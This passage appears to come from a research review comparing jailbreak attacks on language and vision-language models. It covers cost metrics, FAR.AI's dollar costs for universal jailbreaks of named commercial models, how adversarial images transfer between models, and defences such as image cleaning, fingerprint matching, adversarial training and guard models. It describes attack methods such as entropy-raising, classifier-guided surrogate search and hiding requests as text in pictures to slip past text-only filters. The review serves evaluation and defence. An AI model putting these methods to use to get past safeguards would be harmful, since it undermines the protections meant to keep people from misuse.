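A single unit makes these attacks comparable, but the total depends on what is counted. GCG needed 20 times as much computing on the 7-billion-parameter model as on a half-billion-parameter version, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each GCG search step takes about 14 times as much computing even if the model is no harder to break. The 20-fold increase alone therefore doesn't show that larger models resist gradient attacks better. The templates'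 total rises less partly because it includes a judge model that is the same size in both tests. The judge processes about 2,000 tokens per answer, whereas the target generates only 180 to 320. An attacker who reads the answers in person wouldn't need the judge's computing at all.

Their second measure, average efficiency, is the success gained per unit of computing. An attack that rarely works can still score well if it uses little computing. GCG suffixes made on another model succeeded on only 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B but had an efficiency score of 4.9, while the GCG attack that succeeded on 73% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.3. The targets differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the attacks, but it shows why efficiency should be reported with the success rate.

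An evaluator could include a universal trigger by adding $F/N$ to the computing for each request, but the result would then depend on the size of the benchmark. For the same trigger, $F/N$ would be twice as large on JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, as on the 200 HarmBench requests that Ehghaghi and colleagues used.

*Fair ASR* argues against combining everything into one total. Outsiders can't measure the computing inside a commercial model, and two attacks that use equal computing may make very different numbers of calls to it. The number of calls matters because services limit how fast users can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. The paper therefore compares attacks at the same number of calls to the target and reports calls to the attacker's own model separately.

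The number of calls to the target can differ a lot from the number of calls on the attacker's side. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to disguise each request, had an average success rate of 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request, because it may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. Whether this design suits an attacker depends on which calls are harder for them to get.

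*Fair ASR* also leaves a fixed cost uncounted, because it counts calls to the target model but not the work of inventing an attack's templates. CodeAttack's eight templates, which hide a request in a programming task, had an average success rate of 90.7% across five models. A single template succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B in one call. Similarly, a universal trigger made on a surrogate model would have no fixed cost under this measure, since its search makes no calls to the target. Counting only these calls is reasonable if the attacker's main worry is detection, but it understates the effort behind the trigger if expert time is scarce.

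Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, put the cost of extra calls into the success rate itself. In their measure, ASR-STEP, an attack on request $i$ scores

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\; S_i - 0.2\left(\frac{K_i}{B}\right)^2\right\},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, and $B$ is a limit set in advance. A success on the first call scores 1, one that uses half the limit scores 0.95, and one that uses all of it scores 0.8. Menon and Cheng justify the discount by arguing that each call gives the service another chance to spot the attack, although they didn't test any detector.

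Their results show that the discounted score depends heavily on the limit. PAIR's scores on three models fell from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. Each fall is exactly one fifth, which is what the formula gives if every success uses the full limit, so the discounted score adds nothing to the ordinary one for PAIR. GCG's scores fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A success that uses the full limit loses 20% whether the limit is PAIR's 20 steps or GCG's 250, even though 250 calls would give a monitor many more chances to notice the attack. GCG also needs the model's internal parameters, so an attacker would normally run the search on a private copy that the developer can't monitor.

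ASR-STEP does not discount the success of a finished universal trigger that works on its first call. Like *Fair ASR*, it leaves out the one-time work of making the trigger.

The fourth measure comes from *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that makes a model reason about the whole conversation before it replies. The paper defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort per request divided by the success rate, or $c/p_q$ in the notation above, and then divides the cost with the defence by the cost without it. Across seven attacks, this ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122.

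The figure of 122 is uncertain because only two requests succeeded against the defence. It comes from an attack called ICON, whose success rate on 120 requests fell from 86.7% to 1.7% when the defence was added. With the same effort, one more success would have lowered the figure to about 81, and no successes would have made it infinite. Miah and colleagues also measure effort in different units, counting conversation turns for some attacks and separate attempts or search iterations for others. The units cancel when they compare one attack with and without a defence, but would not cancel in a comparison between two different attacks.

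Even so, this measure is the easiest to extend to a universal trigger. The cost per success becomes $(F/N + m)/p_u$, as long as $F$ and $m$ are in the same unit.

| Measure | What it counts | What happens to a universal trigger's fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Computing, averaged over requests | Can be added as $F/N$, but then depends on the size of the benchmark |
| He and colleagues | Calls to the target, with attacker-side calls kept separate | Drops out if the search uses a surrogate model |
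| Menon and Cheng | Success, with a discount for extra calls | Drops out once the trigger is finished |
| Miah and colleagues | Effort divided by success rate | Can be added as $F/N$ if the units match |

A comparison of the two designs should report the success rate, the marginal cost and $F$ separately, so that readers can choose an $N$ that fits the attacker they are worried about.

### What FAR.AI paid for a universal jailbreak

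Timm and colleagues estimated something close to $F$ in dollars. Their July 2026 tests combined 67 known techniques, mostly textual, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. These combinations are reusable recipes, not fixed triggers. From more than 100 million possible combinations, they drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. They ran these through the three rounds of testing described earlier and counted those that passed the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

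| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. Most of the expert's choices used techniques that also raised success in the random search, so the expert mainly concentrated on weaknesses that the random search had already exposed.

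The $58 and $278 are simple averages, which divide the total spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying back gives about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An average of this kind treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. That attacker's cost is roughly

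$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}.$$

As in the study, the attacker first tests each combination on eight requests and runs the full check of 103 attempts, which includes those eight, only on combinations that pass. Suppose each attempt costs two cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the first test. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts and costs 35 cents. If one combination in 100 is universal, the attacker expects to spend $35 to find one. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate further when the successful combinations share many of the same techniques, because they then contain fewer distinct ideas than their number suggests.

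This method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. Skipping the first test raises the costs to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

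FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, $24, compared with $206 under the sequential method. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, but the full results include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 average includes any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain.

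The $14,200 floor for the two strongest models mostly reflects how much FAR.AI tested, since it is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results of the two weaker models. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, for example, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should then expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. The floor converts that kind of bound into dollars, so a test with twice as many failures would roughly double it for the same model.

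Timm and colleagues also excluded any method that repeatedly adjusts an input using the target's answers or gradients, because such searches would have been too expensive to run at this scale. These are the attacks that matter most for a comparison of images. Some of the study's combinations draw the request as text in a picture, but none optimises the pixels, so the $58 does not estimate the cost of making an image like UltraBreak's. It also leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which the calculation assumes the attacker already has.

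Within those limits, the figures show how low a fixed cost can be. Suppose, as hypothetical prices, that a per-query attack on Grok 4.5 cost $1 per request and a universal jailbreak cost five cents per request, and that both succeeded equally often. With $F$ = $58, the universal jailbreak would be cheaper in total from the 62nd request.

### Expert hours, and why serious misuse needs many answers

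Dollar figures based on automated testing leave out the time of skilled people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, records how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes on one leading model because an attack that was already public worked. On another, released six months later, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

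In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives a similar range within a single model. Biological requests took about five hours to jailbreak, while other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Between developers, jailbreaking recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. Each figure may depend on a lucky or unlucky idea, and the same team gets better with practice. If the experts improved between the two tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 40-fold difference understates how much stronger the second model's safeguards were.

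Experts can also succeed where a large automated test finds nothing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Timm and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5 with their 1,500 combinations and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's test, which may explain part of the difference.

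The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the model's release, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed those specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, well below FAR.AI's $14,200 floor. The two figures are compatible because the floor applies only to an attacker who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool.

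The institute spends these hours on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many interactions. Davies contrasts carrying out a harmful process with getting a model to say something toxic once. In the cost model, an attacker who wants one toxic output has an $N$ of 1 and no reason to find a universal trigger. An attacker carrying out a longer process may need dozens or hundreds of answers, including answers to follow-up questions that nobody could have listed in advance. With a universal trigger, that attacker can spread even seven hours of expert work over many requests and doesn't need a new search for each question.

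This is a strong reason to worry about any reusable attack, not just fixed images. The institute's definition covers any attack that works across a range of malicious requests, which includes reusable recipes. When a recipe takes almost no resources to run, as in the example with the easily made picture, a larger $N$ doesn't make a fixed universal trigger the more efficient choice.

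## Testing whether a trigger works on other models

A universal trigger saves work only if it succeeds on the model the attacker wants to use. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't release the models' parameters, so an attacker who wants an optimised image has to make it on an open surrogate model and hope it transfers.

In the earlier cost example, a universal trigger that cost 1,000 to make and worked on 60% of requests became cheaper per success than a per-query attack from the 28th request. If the trigger works on only 5% of requests to the real target, while the per-query attack still works on 80%, it becomes cheaper only from the 471st request. At 1.6% or below, it never becomes cheaper. Per-query attacks that search on a surrogate model can also work less often on the target, but attacks that draw the request as text in an image or sample variants on the target itself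 avoid this problem.

### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test of whether universal images transfer. Most of their models came from Prismatic, a suite of open VLMs that differ in one component or training choice at a time, and they built 18 more on newer language models. They attacked 30 of these VLMs one by one and tried each resulting image on the others. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer on a five-point scale for being both harmful and useful to whoever asked for it. The team converted these ratings to percentages, so their figures are average scores, not success rates.

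Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 search steps, but had little or no effect on any other model. This was true even when the two models had the same visual encoder or the same language model, and whether or not the language model had received refusal training. Changing the training text, which ranged from 416 formulaic pairs of requests and answers to 48,000 varied ones, didn't help either.

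The team then made one image for eight models at once, a method that had helped attacks on image classifiers transfer to other models. They did this for three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on held-out requests, but failed on every model outside that group.

Optimizing an image to jailbreak eight models took about as many steps as optimizing one to jailbreak a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because the search has too many possible images to choose from. Their images had about $10^{1,900,000}$ possible pixel settings, compared with at most about $10^{100}$ combinations for a typical adversarial text suffix. The search can therefore find an image that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models instead of a weakness they share. If so, optimizing against more models won't do much to make the image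 work on others, and the attacker has to restrict the image instead.

### Near relatives, and how long a trigger lasts

The exceptions were models that were almost copies of the attacked one.

| Target model | Score with no attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting point, extra training data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | – | No transfer |
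| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |

The image scored about 87.5% on the attacked model. In two-stage training, developers first train only the layer that joins vision to language, then train that layer and the language model together. This small difference in training was enough to stop the image from working. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends heavily on how visual information enters the language model.

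The last row gives some evidence of what happens to a trigger when a developer updates a model. On the original version, the image raised the score about 57 points above the 30% baseline. After two more training passes through the same data, the gain was about 10 points, roughly a sixth of the original. The extra training wasn't intended to block the image and had nothing to do with safety.

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found the same fragility by changing a model's weights directly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a change of 0.0002 could stop an adversarial image from working.

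An attacker should therefore expect a substantial update to break an optimised image, and to incur the fixed cost again. In the cost example, a trigger that stops working before its 28th request is a loss. But a defender shouldn't treat an update as a fix without retesting, because going from one pass to three is a large change, and a light safety patch might leave more of the effect intact. Updates also don't help people who keep running an old version of an open model, on which the trigger works indefinitely.

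An attacker with several versions of a model can also make triggers that transfer better. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine closely related models, made images on eight at a time and tested each image on the ninth. The images scored close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model, where they did not transfer at all. When the target was the version with three passes, the group's other checkpoints of that model were all earlier, so the image worked on a later version than any it was made on. Few commercial developers publish such a series, but developers of open models sometimes do.

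### What makes the images fragile

Lin and colleagues traced the poor transfer of ordinary adversarial images to two features, one of which is their reliance on a precise pattern in the model's early layers. They mixed the internal signals produced by a jailbreak image with those from a natural photograph, one layer at a time. At layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack still worked when the photograph supplied 40% of the mixture. At layer 11, it worked only when the jailbreak image supplied more than 90%. Another model is unlikely to reproduce such a precise early-layer pattern.

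They also removed one band of visual detail at a time, from coarse shapes to fine texture. Partway through the search, the image depended mostly on coarse content, as natural photographs do. As the search continued, the image depended more on fine texture, until removing a single fine band made it fail. So a longer search can make an image transfer less well to other models, even while it lowers the loss on the surrogate.

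The FORCE attack makes two corrections. It favours images whose early-layer signals can vary without the attack failing, and it scales down fine texture when that texture matters more than coarser content. On Idefics3, an open model, the success rate was 53% without either correction, 55% with the first, 59% with the second, and 64% with both.

### UltraBreak's single surrogate

UltraBreak also restricts the image, requiring it to work when moved, rotated or resized, and it rewards answers for having the right meaning rather than the exact words. Cui and colleagues made the image using one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and removed one part of the method at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives success rates on AdvBench for the models with a text-only result, except LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 91% of requests given the text alone.

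| Version of the attack | Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no image | 10.2% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Image without restrictions | 63.3% | 27.7% | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| Image with exact-word target | 57.7% | 51.5% | 2.9% | 17.3% |
| Full attack | 72.7% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 30.0% |

The unrestricted image behaved much like Schaeffer's. It added 53 points to the text's success rate on the surrogate and an average of 9 points on the three other models. The full attack added about 62 points on the surrogate and an average of about 42 on the others. This is good evidence that a universal image can transfer between open models, and that the attacker's search method greatly affects how well it transfers. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer, so the effect isn't limited to the Qwen family.

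Older attacks failed to transfer in the same tests. UMK, the image and suffix described earlier, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to the surrogate. It averaged 5.2% on the five other models, slightly below the 6.0% with no attack.

The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Cui and colleagues tested three small commercial models on a subset of the requests. They excluded the most harmful requests, partly to limit ethical risk and partly to avoid being banned by the providers.

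| Model | UltraBreak | No attack | UMK | VAJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.8% | 26% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 28% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 32.26% | 20.00% | 14.6% | 11.5% |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 test requests per model, so the gains of 10 to 14 points amount to five to seven extra successes on each. Success rose on all three models, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But some or all of the 12-point average gain could come from UltraBreak's text, because there is no text-only result for these models and the text alone more than doubled success on one open model. The subset also excludes the worst requests, so the 32% doesn't measure how often the attack would work on those.

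UltraBreak was much less effective on larger commercial models, adding two points on GPT-5 and doing worse than no attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute this to model size. When they used surrogates with 2 and 7 billion parameters against Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger target. They expect that attacks built on a larger surrogate could transfer to larger models.

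That may be right, but the test compared different sizes of one developer's models. GPT-5 differs from Qwen2-VL in much more than size, since it has had different safety training and may have filters around it. A larger surrogate would help only if size is the obstacle.

### Dropping the target answer

The reply from He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, is that attackers fix the answer too tightly. Their attack has no target sentence. They found that refusals are decided at the points in an answer where the model is most uncertain about the next word, and that words leading away from a refusal already have a substantial probability there before any attack. The attack raises that uncertainty, measured by the entropy

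$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of word $v$.

Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal with a probability of 70% and a compliant one with a probability of 30%. The entropy is 0.61, and its maximum is 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. Raising the entropy therefore makes compliance more likely without specifying any wording. In this toy case, it can't raise the probability of compliance above 50%, so the attacker still has to rely on sampling to get a compliant opening.

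*Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* reports better transfer than earlier attacks in tests with three VLMs and two benchmarks. Its diagnosis is compatible with Schaeffer's, since one is that the answer is constrained too much and the other is that the image is constrained too little. UltraBreak loosened the constraints on the answer and tightened those on the image, and its ablation suggests that both changes helped.

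### Images made for one request

A per-query image only has to work for one request, which might make it easier to transfer to other models. FORCE tests this. Lin and colleagues made images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and sent them to other models with the plain request. The table covers the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct. They tried either one image per request or up to 100, stopping at the first success. "Ordinary" in the table means a standard gradient search.

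| Target | Ordinary, one image | FORCE, one image | Ordinary, up to 100 | FORCE, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26% | 26% | 61% | 69% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

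The paper reports an average relative improvement of 70% on the three commercial models across three benchmarks. The average absolute gain is 1.3 percentage points, and the "100%" improvement on GPT-5 is one more successful request out of 100.

The high rates on the first three models are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't show how often the plain request succeeds. On AdvBench, the ordinary search succeeded on 35% of requests to LLaVA-1.6 with up to 100 images, and FORCE on 44%. In Cui and colleagues' test, which used a similar judge, the same model complied with 21% of AdvBench requests on a single attempt with no attack. Sending each plain request 100 times might well succeed as often as either method.

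Zhang and colleagues report much higher rates. They made images for each request on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on two other open models, where typed requests succeeded about 5% of the time. Their attack, Jailbreak Connectivity, had an average success rate of 70.0% on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma-3-12B. In the same test, FORCE averaged 66.1% and 74.6%.

They then tested commercial models, again using Qwen3-VL-8B to make the images. Jailbreak Connectivity succeeded on 41.94% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.05% to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.25% and 19.71% for FigStep. It led in all 13 categories on both models. Its averages barely change, to 40% and 47%, without the three disputable advice topics.

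These are by far the highest rates any of these papers reports for optimised images on large commercial models. But the comparison again has no figure for the plain request, so we can't tell how much Jailbreak Connectivity improves on it. Its lead over FigStep is a poor substitute, because FigStep can do worse than no attack.

There is much less evidence on whether universal images work on other models. The image that worked on 34 of 40 unseen requests to Qwen3-VL-8B worked on 22 of 40 sent to InternVL3.5-8B, or 55% (Wilson interval about 40% to 69%). This suggests that the image kept a good part of its effect, but we can't tell how much without the no-attack rate on those 40 requests. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are for per-query images, so they don't show that a universal image works on either model.

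### Surrogates that learn from the target

Jailbreak Connectivity also uses responses from the target models to guide its search, which the other attacks don't. For each target model, the attacker trains two small image classifiers on a collection of jailbreak images, with labels taken from that model's responses. One classifier predicts whether the model will answer or refuse when shown a given image, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. The search then favours images that both classifiers score highly.

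This is still black-box access, since the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. But it's a different test from making an image on one model and trying it on another that the attacker has never queried. Here the attacker has to send the target a stream of jailbreak images before the attack starts, which adds to the fixed cost and gives the provider a chance to notice. If the provider updates the model, the labels may be out of date and the attacker may have to collect them again.

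Much of the attack's success on other models depends on the two classifiers. Without the one that predicts refusals, success fell from 70% to 39% on InternVL3.5-8B and from 79% to 56% on Gemma-3-12B. Without the other, it fell to 55% and 54%, respectively. Removing either classifier made little difference on the source model, where the attacker has the real parameters.

### Whether the results conflict

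Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the papers tested.

| Test | Trigger | Contact with the target beforehand | Text sent with the image | Best result on large commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Universal | None | Request | Not tested |
| UltraBreak | Universal | None | Request in a fixed template | 2 points above no attack |
| FORCE | Per-query | None | Request | 19%, with up to 100 images |
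| Jailbreak Connectivity | Per-query | Responses used to train classifiers | Request | 47% |

Schaeffer's and UltraBreak's results are consistent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they don't claim transferable images are impossible, and that a different search might have changed their findings. UltraBreak is a different search, and it also transfers poorly without its restrictions.

The studies also use different judges. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the HarmBench classifier because its verdicts often didn't match their own judgments, whereas UltraBreak's success rates depend on it. UltraBreak still shows transfer under StrongREJECT, which scores answer quality. It raised the average score on AdvBench from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

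The results for FORCE still conflict. In its developers' tests, a single FORCE image succeeded on 4% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1% to Llama-3.2-Vision. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it averaged 66% and 75% on two newer open models, without the help of classifiers. The source model, requests and judge all differed, and any of these might explain the gap. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B may be a much better surrogate than LLaVA-1.5-7B. No experiment separates these explanations, and I would want a replication before relying on the higher figures.

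In the ablation of Jailbreak Connectivity, removing the path between two images lowered success on the source model from 75% to 29%. This is puzzling because the attacker builds the path from two images that already work on that model.

### Drawn pictures need no surrogate

An attacker who puts the request in an image as text avoids most of these difficulties. FigStep's image contains words, and any model that reads text well enough will recognize them. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate, gradients or classifiers, and a routine update that slightly changes the model's parameters is unlikely to stop it from reading the text.

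Pictures with the request written in them fail for a different reason. The model reads the request and refuses it, so their success also varies between models, as FigStep's results on newer models showed. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, so these attacks also stop working over time, but usually because someone has deliberately defended against them.

On open models, drawn pictures transfer about as well as the best universal image, as the earlier comparison of FigStep and UltraBreak showed. On GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jailbreak Connectivity beat FigStep by about 25 points, but FigStep dates from 2023. Two of the newer picture puzzles by Azulay and colleagues succeeded on nearly half of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, about the same as Jailbreak Connectivity. The requests, judges and numbers of attempts differed, so these results don't show that the attacks are equally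 strong, but they do show that an attacker can reach similar rates without optimising any pixels.

### What a transfer claim needs

Niu and colleagues reported that images made on versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to four other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues took the request from one of Niu's published examples, gave it to the target model, LLaVA, without an image, and got an almost identical harmful answer. The success rate Niu's team reported on LLaVA, about 25%, was also close to the rate Schaeffer's team measured on their own models without an attack. Many of the differences between conditions in Niu's results were around 5 points, while Schaeffer's team saw scores vary by 10 points from random sampling alone.

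An evaluator following the comparison steps given earlier would catch most of this by measuring every baseline, including the text-only one, on each target model. Baselines from the surrogate can't replace these, because models differ widely in how often they comply without the trigger.

A transfer claim needs some further controls:

1. Report success on the surrogate with held-out requests. If the trigger fails there, its failure elsewhere shows nothing about transfer.
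2. State how the target is related to the surrogate, including its developer, visual encoder, language model and training. Success on a sibling model doesn't predict success on a stranger.
3. Count every query sent to the target before the test, whether to train a classifier, choose among images or adjust the text.
4. Choose the trigger on one set of target models and test it on another. Trying 20 images on a target and reporting the best is a search on that target.
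5. Record the exact model version and date, and run the finished trigger again after an update without changing it.

The last control takes the least work, since the trigger already exists, and for a commercial model it is the only direct way to find out how long a trigger keeps working. Schaeffer's checkpoints are versions of one small research model, and the tests of UltraBreak, FORCE and Jailbreak Connectivity on commercial models cover one version of each model.

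## Testing each design against safeguards

A universal image is the same in every request, so a defender who obtains one copy can block the others and train the model to resist them. Per-query images vary, but an attacker who searches for them on the live model leaves a record of failed attempts, up to 7,200 per request in the Best-of-N tests.

Attacks that use a universal image also tend to leave the harmful words in the typed prompt, where a text filter can read them, while attacks such as FigStep tend to draw them inside the picture. A safeguard can therefore stop one design and miss the other, so an evaluator has to test both.

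### Cleaning images and recognising old ones

Some defences change every picture before the model sees it. *SHIELD* (2025) lists several kinds, including turning the image into text, smoothing out pixel noise, masking irrelevant patches and checking embeddings for inconsistencies. Smoothing should most weaken optimised images that depend on fine texture. It should have little effect on pictures of written words, because the service has to keep words legible for ordinary users.

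There is little evidence on whether optimised images still work after preprocessing. Zhang and colleagues report that their Jailbreak Connectivity images stayed effective after resizing, compression, cropping and blur, but the main paper gives no success rates for these tests. An evaluator should measure each attack with and without preprocessing, and also check how much the preprocessing impairs the model's ability to read harmless images.

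Matching checks uploaded images against a list of known ones without changing them. The service computes a short fingerprint of each upload, which barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and compares it with a list of blocked fingerprints. Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits, and two images match if they differ in at most ten. If the bits of unrelated images were as random as coin tosses, a harmless image would match a given blocked one about once in 100 million times. A service that receives 100 million images a day would then wrongly block about one a day for each fingerprint on its list, or about 1,000 a day with a list of 1,000. Real fingerprints are less random, so the true error rate would be higher.

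Matching therefore suits a universal image, which needs one entry. It does little against per-query images, because each request brings a new one. There is little published evidence on how well matching works for jailbreak images. For text, Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have already patched the exact wording.

### Is blocking one image enough?

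If effective images lie in a connected region, as Zhang and colleagues argue, an attacker can replace a blocked image with another from the same region. They also report that images along one of their paths differ substantially in appearance, which would make them harder to match to a blocked image. But they connected just one pair of images, on one model, with no safeguard in place.

A direct test would first set the matcher's threshold so that it rarely blocks harmless pictures, then block one image from a path and count how many of the others the matcher catches. The evaluator would then run the uncaught images against the defended model to see whether they still work. Repeating this for many pairs, on several models, would show whether such paths are common. Sampling images to the side of a path, as well as along it, would show whether the path belongs to a wider region.

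Another experiment would be to train the model on a few images from a path, then test it on the remaining images and on some from a new search. If training on a few images stopped all the others, the connection between them would help the defender.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful inputs. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for attacks on the current version of the model and trains the model to refuse despite them. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to VLMs in a method called SafeMLLM.

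Each round has two steps. The first holds the model fixed and adjusts two short blocks of embedding vectors, $P_h$ before the harmful request $q$ and $P_t$ after it. These stand in for an adversarial image and a text suffix. The search makes an agreeing answer $c$ more likely, especially relative to a refusal $r$. The second step holds the blocks fixed and trains the model to minimise

$$-\log p(r) \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{p(r)}{p(r)+p(c)} \;+\; L_{\text{utility}},$$

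where both probabilities are conditional on $P_h$, $q$ and $P_t$. The first term rewards refusing, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, rewards preferring the refusal to the agreement. The last term is the loss on ordinary questions about images, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

The table gives average success rates on two LLaVA models, the only ones for which the team could also test an existing safety-tuned version, VLGuard. AutoDAN evolves a separate text prompt for each request.

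| Attack | Design | Original model | Ordinary safety tuning | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Universal image | 67.0% | 62.0% | 3.0% |
| VAJM | Universal image | 48.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GCG | Universal text suffix | 63.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Per-query text | 82.5% | 71.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | Drawn picture | 43.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Drawn and generated picture | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |

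Ordinary tuning nearly eliminated the two attacks that put readable words in a picture but did little against ImgJP. Being universal or per-query doesn't fully explain the difference, because AutoDAN, a per-query attack, also kept working, and VAJM, a universal one, mostly stopped working. A better explanation is that a model can learn from examples to refuse text in pictures, but an attacker with white-box access can search for new weaknesses after the tuning.

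Yin and colleagues made new adversarial images on each defended model, so their results measure how well an attack works when it is rebuilt against the defence. This is a much harder test than replaying old images. However, they kept the search budgets of the original attacks, and an attacker who searched longer or tailored the search to SafeMLLM might do better. The models are also old, and some of the tests are small. FigStep had no successes in 50 requests per model, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

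Training took around four hours per model on one graphics processor, using 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless examples. Using a few vectors instead of optimising a real image cut each round on LLaVA-13B from 264 seconds to 39, and ImgJP's success rate was 0% either way. These times are for models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how much computation it would take to train a frontier model this way.

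The main danger of this training is that models refuse too many ordinary questions. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the trained 13-billion-parameter models scored between 6.8 and 7.5 out of 10 on ordinary image questions. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP scored about 2 when trained without the utility term, because they refused so often.

### Do filters read the picture?

Many services put a guard model in front of the VLM to block harmful requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent three guards the same 100 plainly worded requests, first as typed text and then as text in a picture.

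| Guard | Blocked when typed | Blocked as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (reads text only) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (reads text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) | 99 | 99 |

The two text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests shown as pictures, because the images never reached them. On Pixtral-12B, a model that often answers requests shown as pictures, the picture attack succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

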